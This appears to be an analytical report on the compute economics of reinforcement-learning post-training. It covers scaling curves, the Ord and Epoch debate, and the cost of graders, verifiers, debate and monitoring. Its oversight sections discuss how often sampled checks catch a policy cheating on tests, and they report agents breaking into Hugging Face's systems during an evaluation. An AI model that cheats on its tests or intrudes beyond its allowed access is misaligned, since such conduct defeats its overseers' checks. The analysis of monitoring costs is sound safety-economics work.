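Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B, the efficiency term, sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. With B at 2, close to the fitted value for their final recipe, tripling the compute from C_mid takes a run from 50 to 90 percent of its total gain, and tripling it again adds only another 9 percentage points.

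A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted its performance up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a bigger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences in ceiling between recipes mean little. The forecasts extend to only two or three times the compute used to fit them, and they cover only the kind of problem the model was trained on.

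Computing the model's last layer at 32-bit precision, which reduces small mismatches between the generating and training software, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function, larger batches and longer rollouts also raised it, though the last two slowed progress at first. Scout, the larger model, passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that model used. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

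Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into one recipe, ScaleRL. When they reversed these choices one at a time, the performance ceiling hardly changed, so the value of any one fix evidently depends on the rest of the recipe. A run that levels off may therefore have reached the limit of its recipe, data or base model, and performance can rise again if the developer changes one of these.

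Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a curve with no ceiling. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and measured the fraction of test problems each model failed, L, which fell as a power of compute:

log L = −k log C + E.

With k at 0.1, for example, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. Larger models had a higher k, but it levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. Repeating a small set of problems worked nearly as well as supplying new ones, which makes a shortage of problems less of a worry, at least for small runs. The runs in these experiments used at most around 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the reinforcement learning compute in Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

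The choice of curve matters to anyone planning a larger run, and early data may not settle it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-parameter model. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that mixed in programming problems levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

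*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that scaling depends on how the base model and the problem set interact, as well as on total compute. There may therefore be no single scaling exponent.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) has since shown success on training problems rising log-linearly with the number of steps, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear gains sustained over many thousands of steps. Both companies present this as good news, and it does show that their training remained stable. But log-linear improvement is the pattern Ord criticizes. Going from step 1,000 to step 10,000 improves results only as much as going from step 100 to step 1,000 did, and it takes ten times as many steps.

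### Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and the other against the compute used to answer. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 essay by Ord, compares their slopes. Accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with a hundred times more compute for answering, and from about 33 to 66 percent with a hundred times more reinforcement learning. The training line is roughly half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 percent by training alone would take 10,000 times more compute.

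His figure is rounded up, but his conclusion holds under either of two more precise estimates. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute implies that a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3, where accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold range of compute, implies about 7,400 times as much.

Ord also checked the rule by comparing models. If 10,000 times more training is worth 100 times more inference, ten times more training should be worth about three times more inference. That fits o3, which matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's reinforcement learning compute, so the comparison can't test the rule.

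On these numbers, early reinforcement learning cut the tokens needed for a given result by two-thirds and added perhaps 9 percent to the cost of training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the same saving multiplies the cost of training by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4, whose launch video included a chart suggesting that the two were about equal. He expected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to get there soon, and predicted "another jump or two" in reasoning before cheap scaling ended.

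The end may be less abrupt than that sounds, because a widely used model costs so much to run. For a developer that has spent $200 million on each stage, ten times more reinforcement learning costs an extra $1.8 billion. If this cuts running costs by two-thirds at a given level of performance, it pays for itself once those costs would otherwise have exceeded $2.7 billion. A large developer might well accept that. The next tenfold increase would cost another $18 billion, which far fewer developers could justify.

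Ord also estimates that a gain the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. He combines his slope with two older estimates, one of them from work on board games, that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. He calls the result an educated guess, and it deserves much less weight than the chart reading.

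### One bit per rollout

Ord's other argument concerns how much a model can learn from each unit of compute, and it does not rely on charts. It appears in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Ord estimates that each token still carries about 3 bits of information late in training, when the model can already predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single result. That result carries at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The model can therefore learn at most 0.0001 bits per token, about a thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure. For an agent that writes a million tokens before the check, the gap is a factor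 of 3 million.

Ord notes that the calculation limits how much a model could learn, rather than measuring how much it does learn. He adds that partial credit would supply more than one bit, and that a bit about whether a solution works may be worth far more than a bit about the exact wording of a website comment.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero suggests that this last caveat matters a lot. Its accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold, even though the checks on its 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 0.7 megabytes. Counting bits is a poor way to predict benchmark gains, whatever the actual limits on reinforcement learning are.

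A likely explanation is that the base model already has most of the methods it needs, and training mainly changes which ones it uses. Cheng and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Picking the best of three or four known strategies takes very little information. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though it might have appeared if they had sampled more answers from the base model.

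Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives depth in the areas a developer trains on, but not the breadth that pretraining gives. The evidence is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to a Qwen model and a Gemma model, the models' performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks it had not seen, but its announcement does not describe how much those tasks differed from the training tasks.

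The argument implies that the inefficiency of reinforcement learning could raise post-training's share of compute. Going from 10,000-token rollouts to million-token ones takes a hundred times as many tokens for the same number of rewards. A developer that wants agents capable of long tasks, and has no better way to train them, would have to use more compute for reinforcement learning.

### Epoch AI's reply

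The most direct reply to Ord is Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* Epoch agrees with much of his case. When a model can already solve a problem by thinking longer, it often seems cheaper to pay for the extra thinking than for more training. Epoch also accepts that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure and doubts that high running costs will last.

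Epoch objects that Ord estimated slopes from a handful of points, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers. The objection is partly right. Ord found a later version of the o1 chart that labels the relative scale and confirms the hundredfold range, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the absolute amounts of compute or what else changed as compute increased.

Its better objection is that the slope isn't fixed. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's performance rose more than twice as steeply with compute as that of a recipe based on GRPO, although at far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of training costs, and Epoch thinks better training tasks have probably improved the returns since. If the slope in Ord's chart doubled, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would improve performance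 as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute does. Better methods would increase the gain from that step, but starting from parity with pre-training, it would still multiply total training compute by 5.5.

Epoch illustrates the fall in running costs with the cost of scoring about 27 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach that score in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 charges more per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch estimates that running costs generally fall very roughly five to ten times a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models responsible for part of that trend.

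This is a good answer to the claim that the burden is permanent. It gives less support to the claim that reinforcement learning repays more compute, and may even weaken it. In the $2.7 billion example, the extra training paid for itself by saving tokens, and those savings shrink if tokens are about to get much cheaper.

More recent evidence suggests that training does not always make answers longer. During reinforcement learning, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further as its answers lengthened again.

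AIME scores can add little more evidence to this dispute. Microsoft AI reports 97.0 percent on the 2025 test, which leaves almost no room to measure how much scores rise with more reinforcement learning compute.

### The best split between the stages

A developer deciding on the next run compares reinforcement learning with pretraining as well as with inference. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *a* points and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds *b*. At the best split, one more unit of compute must be worth the same in either stage. Since the value of a unit is proportional to *a* divided by pretraining compute, or *b* divided by reinforcement learning compute, the best post-training share is

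b / (a + b).

Ord guesses that 100 times more pretraining is worth a million times more reinforcement learning. Two tenfold increases in pretraining would then match six in reinforcement learning, so *a* is three times *b* and the best share for reinforcement learning is 25 percent of the budget. Doubling *b*, as Epoch's ScaleRL example might suggest, raises that share to 40 percent. Even Ord's very pessimistic estimate therefore supports a higher share than DeepSeek, Google or the K2-Horizon developers seem to have reached.

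The formula assumes that both kinds of return stay logarithmic and simply add together. Shen and colleagues tested the split directly with their small chess models, and found that the stages interact. They ran reinforcement learning from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, and summarised the results as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref),

where L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is reinforcement learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference level. Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning. The slope g also rose with T, so a model that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

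With a small budget, most extra compute was best used for pretraining, because reinforcement learning did little for a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent for the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues also used the fitted law to simulate larger models, choosing the best model size for each budget. In those simulations, the share rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million.

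That is close to the 25 percent from Ord's numbers, but I wouldn't conclude much from the agreement. The chess simulations stopped at 10²¹ FLOP, at least ten thousand times less than the largest language model runs use. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same relationships between pretraining and later gains, but that experiment did not search for the best split.

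The answer also depends on which measure of success the developer wants to improve. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the chess models' chance of solving a puzzle on one attempt. It did much less to raise their chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute for that goal.

Both stages may warrant a substantial part of the budget, whatever the slopes of their scaling curves, because they teach different things. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no one writes exercises for. Reinforcement learning teaches things that text rarely contains, such as how to recover from a failed command three hours into a software task. Even if reinforcement learning's best share were 5 percent for skills that either stage can teach, a developer might spend most of its compute on it to teach skills that can only be learned through practice.

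### The predictions and the disclosures of 2026

Neither Ord nor Epoch forecasts a number for post-training's share of training compute, but their arguments imply different paths. If Ord is right, the share will climb quickly to about half and then stall, because few developers can afford the next tenfold increase and extra compute will go to inference instead. Epoch's convergence argument also implies that growth will slow near parity, but the share could keep rising if better methods and new kinds of task make the compute worth buying. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the share will rise slowly as budgets grow.

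Cursor's own training compute has passed parity. In the two months between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, it nearly doubled, and total compute grew about 1.7 times. This is expected beyond parity, where the total grows almost as fast as the developer's own training. At that pace, Cursor's own training would grow more than fortyfold in a year, far above the fourfold growth of frontier budgets.

Cursor could do this because its runs were well below the frontier and it started from a finished base model, so it didn't have to choose between the two stages as OpenAI and Google must. It does have to choose for its next model, which it is training from scratch. Evidently it doesn't expect more reinforcement learning on the same base to be enough.

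Ord's objection does not yet apply to developers with low ratios, such as DeepSeek with V3.2 and the institute behind K2-Horizon. Either could use ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning and still less than double its total training compute.

There is little public evidence of how much of their training compute the largest developers use for post-training. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling reinforcement learning compute, which suggests that this compute was growing but doesn't give its ratio to pretraining compute. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) claims that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at frontier laboratories, but its leading example is Composer 1.5, built on a base model of unknown size. Meta and Microsoft AI published long training curves but not post-training's share of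 compute. That share can't be inferred from the number of steps, since R1-Zero's thousands of steps took very little compute compared with pretraining.

A real test of Ord's prediction would need the reinforcement learning and pretraining compute for two successive models from a developer that paid for both stages and had already reached parity between them. Only xAI has claimed to meet those conditions, and it has not published how much compute it used to train Grok 4.

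## 2025 and 2026: what graders, reward models and critics cost inside a large run

When a developer doubles its reinforcement learning compute, most of the increase goes to generating more rollouts and updating the policy on them. In one well-documented set of timings from 2025, grading took 5 to 13 percent of the time in each step. But the largest grader in those runs was half the size of the policy, and developers have since begun using graders that are as large as the policy and write out their reasoning before giving a score.

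### Where the time goes in a step

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 32 H800 chips. Each step used 128 prompts, with eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens per prompt. They tried three kinds of grader: a rule for mathematics, a sandbox that ran test cases for code, and a 7-billion-parameter judge model for questions without a simple check.

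| Grader | Generating rollouts | Grading | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (mathematics) | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Test cases (code) | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Judge model | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Running tests took up more of the step than running the judge. Programs for about 5 percent of coding prompts hit the 30-second time limit and delayed the rest.

Other papers report similar shares for generation. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70 percent with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports 70 to 80 percent. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 of 3,135 seconds, or 62 percent, before any improvements.

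In an agent run, the model must also wait for the programs it calls. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes GPUs sitting idle while a virtual machine or code interpreter responds. Moonshot moved the heaviest environments onto separate services and kept many rollouts going at once, so the GPUs could work on one while another waited. A split like the one in the table above would count this waiting as generation, so a high generation figure for an agent run may partly reflect time spent running software on ordinary CPUs.

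### Why chips wait for the longest rollout

Most answers are short and a few are very long. In Gao and colleagues' runs, three-quarters of the answers ended within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. If all answers are generated at the same speed, three-quarters of them are finished after 7 percent of the generation phase. *APRIL* (2025) found the same pattern with a higher limit. More than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, while the longest came close to 32,768.

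The processors on one server were nearly 80 percent busy when generation started, but went idle once they finished their short answers, because the update has to wait for the last answer. *Fast LLM Post-training* found that about half of all GPU time in a training trace for a 32-billion-parameter model was spent waiting for the slowest worker.

Gao and colleagues reduced the wait by starting 25 percent more prompts and answers than a step needed and keeping the first to finish. Leftover prompts go into a queue, and the software later runs them together in a step reserved for long answers. Combined with changes to the other stages, this made training 2.03 to 2.56 times faster than veRL, a widely used open system, without a visible loss of accuracy. Moonshot instead pauses a long rollout and resumes it in the next step. Other developers let generation and training run independently, but the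 policy then learns from answers that an older version of it wrote.

When generation gets faster, grading takes up a larger share of the remaining time. In the coding run, grading's share rose from 13 to nearly 22 percent once the long answers were set apart. In a run on mixed tasks with a smaller model, rescheduling the grading raised the overall speedup from 1.30 to 2.01 times, which cut the remaining time by about 35 percent. Some of that gain may have come from freeing the chips that the judge had occupied.

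### Why developers returned to model graders

DeepSeek used rule-based rewards in R1 to avoid reward hacking, but these work only where software can check the result. They can't grade an essay, or a proof, where the reasoning itself has to be graded.

Most of the graders that have come back into use differ from InstructGPT's reward model, which returned a single number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score. Developers can give it a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, and change the rubric without training a new grader.

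DeepSeek had already done something similar before R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, and DeepSeek took a vote among several of its judgments. On RewardBench, which tests how well models pick the better of two answers, a vote of six used six times the grading compute and raised V3's score modestly, from 87.0 to 89.6.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the rewards depend on the type of task. Reasoning and agent tasks kept rule-based outcome rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. General tasks used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek trained on all these tasks in one stage so that the model would not lose one skill while learning another. The published post-training budget combines grading with everything else, and the benchmark results can't separate the rubrics'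 contribution from that of the specialists and the larger budget.

### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own grader

Moonshot had Kimi K2 grade its own work on tasks like creative writing. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as what Moonshot calls the critic, comparing the answers in pairs and ranking them. The critic uses three sets of rubrics: general values for the assistant, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and instructions that human annotators wrote for particular situations.

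A model that grades itself could drift towards whatever it already tends to write. To prevent this, Moonshot kept training the grader on rollouts from tasks with checkable answers, expecting better grading there to carry over to tasks without them. It also used separate graders for some tasks, including a judge that looks for unsupported factual claims and a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

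In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena, where users choose between anonymous answers. This ranking is consistent with the self-grading having worked, but it also reflects the rest of K2's training.

Pairwise grading can take a lot of compute. If K2 writes eight answers and compares every pair, it makes 28 comparisons and reads each answer seven times. At 2N FLOP per token, reading alone adds 14N per answer token to the 8N that the policy uses for generation and updating, so the cost factor k is 2.75 for those prompts. A sorting procedure needs at most 17 comparisons, which would lower k to about 2.1. Either figure would be higher if the grader wrote long explanations.

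DeepSeek dropped single-number reward models in V4, released in 2026. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to answer. DeepSeek claims that this makes scoring robust and requires only a small, varied set of human labels, because the grader can use the policy's reasoning.

Using one network as both policy and grader saves the memory a second model would take, but it doesn't save operations, because the network still has to process each answer and generate an assessment. Self-grading is also a less independent check than a separate grader, since the policy may miss errors for the same reason it made them.

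V4 also changed how DeepSeek combines its specialist models. DeepSeek says it first trains the specialists by supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merges them into one model by on-policy distillation. Distillation replaces the final reinforcement learning stage in V3.2.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollouts and the specialists act as teachers. At each token, a teacher computes the probability it would have given to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

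L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ πᵢ),

where π_θ is the student, πᵢ is teacher i, wᵢ is that teacher's weight, and KL measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback at every token instead of one reward at the end. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared the full distributions, because estimates from the sampled token alone made training unstable.

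A teacher reading a rollout uses as much compute as an overseer of the same size reading it. One teacher per rollout raises compute from 8N to 10N per token, and ten teachers reading every rollout would raise it to 28N. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so a teacher of that size would use 9.8 × 10²² FLOP to read a trillion tokens, about 1 percent of the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek accepted the extra compute to make the model more capable, in a stage where it had used a grader a year earlier.

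### DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained verifier, and a check on the verifier

The most carefully described grader of this period checks mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Reinforcement learning then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Apart from a check on format, the reward was

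1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 earns full marks even if the errors it lists do not exist. To fix this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed errors were real and justified the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

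The average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so part of the gain could have come without any improvement in the analyses. Better evidence is that the mathematicians found the finished system's labels agreed well with their own.

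Those labels came from an automated process. For each new proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses. If an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm the problem. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to an expert or are thrown away. This process replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

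Checking proofs this way takes far more compute than generating them. Suppose the verifier writes eight analyses, half of them report a problem, and the meta-verifier checks each of those four analyses four times. If every text is as long as the proof, the eight analyses take 32N FLOP per token of proof and the 16 checks take 96N. The total, 128N, is 16 times the compute needed to generate the proof and train on it. Like the automated step labels of 2024, this is practical for a training set but hardly for every rollout.

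With the verifier in place, DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and assess each one. The proof's score had a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment's score 0.24. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes in them. Self-grading in general carries this risk, because a model can be good at using someone else's criticism and still judge its own work poorly.

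Grading inside this run took much less compute than the labelling. If all the texts are equally long, the verifier uses 4N to read each proof and write an analysis, and a further check uses 6N to read the proof and the self-assessment and write a verdict. Generating the proof and self-assessment and updating the policy on them takes 16N. Grading therefore multiplies the run's compute by 26/16, or about 1.6, not counting the compute that trained the verifier.

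The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts, not the verifier, graded these results. The model relied on heavy checking while answering. Its search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem. DeepSeek later used the same data and reward method for V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model trained only on reasoning tasks.

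### The cost factor for four overseers

The following figures are calculated from a baseline of 8N FLOP per rollout token, which is the policy's own compute. An overseer of the policy's size that reads every rollout adds 2N, so k is 10/8, or 1.25. (The figure for R1's recipe was lower, at 1.2, because that baseline included a reference model.) If the overseer also writes a criticism as long as the rollout, it adds another 2N.

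Training the overseer on its criticisms takes more compute than producing them. The update has to process both the rollout and the criticism, because the criticism only makes sense in the context of the rollout. For each rollout token, that means two tokens at 6N each, or 12N, on top of the 4N for reading the rollout and writing the criticism. Adding this 16N to the baseline of 8N triples the total to 24N.

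| Overseer | Added FLOP per rollout token | k in FLOP | k in chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the policy's size, reads | 0.2N | 1.025 | 1.01 |
| Policy's size, reads | 2N | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Policy's size, reads and writes | 4N | 1.5 | 1.84 |
| Policy's size, reads, writes and trains | 16N | 3 | 2.3 |

The FLOP column counts one check of every rollout by the overseer. It leaves out the compute for attention, for reading the rubric, for any earlier training of the overseer, and for any extra training steps the policy might need to reach the same skill. Leaving out attention matters most for long agent rollouts. A token in the criticism has, on average, three times as much text before it as a token in the rollout, so the true k for an overseer that writes criticism would be higher.

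Treating FLOP as a measure of cost also assumes that all the work uses the chips equally well. The last column instead uses the speeds from Gao and colleagues' mathematics run, where 6N of updating took 23 percent of the step and 2N of generation took 72 percent. An overseer can read a finished rollout all at once, at about the speed of an update, so 2N of reading would take 7.7 percent of the original step. Adding that to the 95 percent that went to generation and updating, then dividing by the same 95 percent, gives a k of 1.08. Criticisms have to be written token by token, which would take another 72 percent of the original step if they varied in length as much as the rollouts did.

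The usual rule that k is higher in chip time than in FLOP holds for the overseer that writes without training, but not for overseers that only read or for one that trains on everything it writes. A developer that wants to spend less chip time on oversight should therefore prefer short verdicts, at least where they are as accurate as long ones. Developers use reasoning graders because they believe long verdicts are often more accurate.

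An overseer that only reads and is half the policy's size should have a k of 1.125 in FLOP and about 1.04 in chip time. In Gao and colleagues' run with a judge, grading took 7 percent of the step and everything else took 93, which gives a measured k of 1.075. But in the mathematics run, which used a rule as its grader, the same stage took 5 percent of the step, so the judge didn't account for all of the 7 percent. Measured against the mathematics run, the judge's k was only about 1.02. The two runs used different questions, so the comparison supports only a rough estimate that the judge added a few percent.

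Poor scheduling could easily waste more compute than the judging itself uses. Gao and colleagues note that many systems reserve chips for the judge, for example a quarter of the cluster. If the policy still needs as many chips as before, the run needs a third more chips in total, for a k of 1.33. In their test, the processors on the judge's reserved chip were busy only 22.6 percent of the time. They moved the judge onto the chips that generate rollouts, where it could run during idle time.

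Other kinds of oversight could run in the same gaps. When a cluster spends half its time waiting for long rollouts, an overseer could read the short ones during the wait and add very little to the length of the step. It would still have to read the longest rollout after the others had finished. This idle time is also temporary, because developers are working hard to eliminate it for their own reasons.

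### Checking a sample, and critics that argue

If the overseer checks only a fraction p of the rollout tokens, the cost factor falls to

1 + p(k − 1).

Checking a tenth of the rollouts gives a k of 1.05 with the overseer that reads and writes, and 1.2 with the one that also trains. The same formula applies when a run has several kinds of task. If a fifth of the tokens come from open-ended tasks that need a trained grader with a k of 3, and rules grade the rest using almost no compute, k for the whole run is 1.4.

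Sampling is a good way to discover a bad habit. Suppose 1 percent of the 1,024 rollouts in a step involve cheating on the tests, and the overseer always recognises it. A random tenth of the rollouts has a 64 percent chance of including at least one case, rising to over 99 percent after five steps. But sampling does little to prevent the habit, because nine out of ten cheating rollouts still earn their reward and teach the policy to cheat again. A developer could instead have the small overseer read everything and send the most suspicious tenth to the overseer that writes. That costs 1.075, but it misses any cheating that the small overseer can't recognise.

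Debate is among the oversight methods that use the most compute. Two critics of the policy's size take turns arguing about whether a rollout is good, and a judge of the same size reads the rollout and the arguments. Suppose each critic takes three turns, each a tenth as long as the rollout. Together, the critics use 4N to read the rollout and 2.4N to process the six turns, because each critic writes three and reads the other three. The judge uses 3.2N. The total of 9.6N gives a k of 2.2, provided each critic keeps its earlier computations in memory instead of starting again at every turn.

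The length of the turns affects k more than anything else. If each turn were as long as the rollout, k would be 6.25. Training the two critics on the short version of the debate would add 19.2N and bring k to 4.6. Debating only a tenth of the rollouts would cut that to 1.36. The turns also have to run in sequence, so wall-clock time would grow faster than the number of operations.

All these factors depend on how much compute the developer would have used anyway. V4's policy already reads answers to open-ended tasks, writes assessments and trains on grading. If that work comes to 24N per token, a further overseer that reads every rollout adds 2N to 24N, so its k is 1.08 in FLOP instead of 1.25. When developers adopt large graders to make their models more capable, each additional overseer therefore adds a smaller percentage to the compute bill, although it takes as many operations as before.

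## What an oversight scheme adds to the total cost as the share rises

An oversight scheme that multiplies the cost of post-training by k raises the total cost of training by s(k − 1), where s is post-training's share before the scheme. The table applies this to shares from different periods.

| Case | Post-training share | Added to total, k = 1.25 | Added to total, k = 2 | Added to total, k = 3 |
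|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.75% | 0.4% | 1.75% | 3.5% |
| R1 | 5% | 1.25% | 5% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, minimum | 9% | 2.25% | 9% | 18% |
| Parity with pretraining | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 21% | 85% | 170% |

By the earlier FLOP estimates, k is 1.25 when an overseer the same size as the policy reads every rollout, and 3 when the overseer also writes a criticism of each rollout and trains on it. A k of 2 is slightly less than the estimate for a short debate, and takes as much compute as running all of post-training twice.

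Doubling the cost of post-training would have added less than 2 percent to InstructGPT's total training cost, but it adds 50 percent at parity, when post-training and pretraining cost the same. For a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining, this adds $2 million if post-training costs $2 million and $200 million at parity. Most of the rise in percentage overhead comes before parity. A given scheme's overhead is 29 times higher at parity than it would have been for InstructGPT, but only 1.7 times higher at Composer 2.5's share than at parity, because a scheme that multiplies post-training cost by k can never add more than k − 1 times the original total.

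The rows use different units. InstructGPT's share is in FLOP, R1's is in GPU-hours, and Cursor hasn't said what its 85 percent measures. In chip time, the estimates of k were 1.08 for the overseer that reads and 2.3 for the one that trains, so if post-training were half of the total, they would add about 4 and 65 percent to that total.

The estimates of k also assume that post-training is all reinforcement learning. Most of InstructGPT's post-training was probably ordinary next-token training mixed into the updates, which an overseer would have had no reason to read. Reading only the rollouts would have added about 0.05 percent to the total instead of 0.4 percent. If a third of Cursor's own compute went to continued pretraining, the same overseer would add 14 percent to Composer 2.5's total instead of 21 percent.

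Even so, an oversight scheme whose cost was once negligible can now cost as much as a large part of pretraining. Whether developers should expect this depends mostly on k, and there are several reasons to expect k to be low.

### When reading is enough

A model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP per token to read a rollout, and 8N to generate it and train on it. If pre-training and post-training used equal compute, an overseer a tenth of the policy's size would add little more than 1 percent to the total, even if it read every rollout in full.

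OpenAI runs a system built on this principle. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early signs that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced in response. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

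OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, though it says this varies substantially between workloads. In reinforcement learning, the monitored inference is the generation of rollouts, which by the FLOP rule takes 2N of the 8N FLOPs per token. Monitoring therefore adds 0.4N, and k is 1.05. If the 20 percent instead refers to chip time, and generation takes 72 percent of each step as in Gao and colleagues' mathematics run, k is about 1.14. When post-training costs as much as pre-training, monitoring would then add between 2.5 and 7 percent to the total cost of training, or $10 million to $29 million for a developer that spends $200 million on each stage.

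Most of that cost probably comes from the investigators. The classifiers add little computation because they inspect internal activity that the policy has already computed. A classifier that is just a weighted sum of 10,000 numbers takes about 20,000 FLOP per token, while a policy with 100 billion active parameters takes 200 billion FLOP to generate that token.

An increase of 2.5 to 7 percent seems too small to justify eWeek's description of the overhead as a "hidden operational tax" and a fundamental economic shift in how developers train frontier models (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the estimate reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It appears to be the only figure a large developer has published for this kind of overhead,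 and no developer seems to have published one as a share of total training compute.

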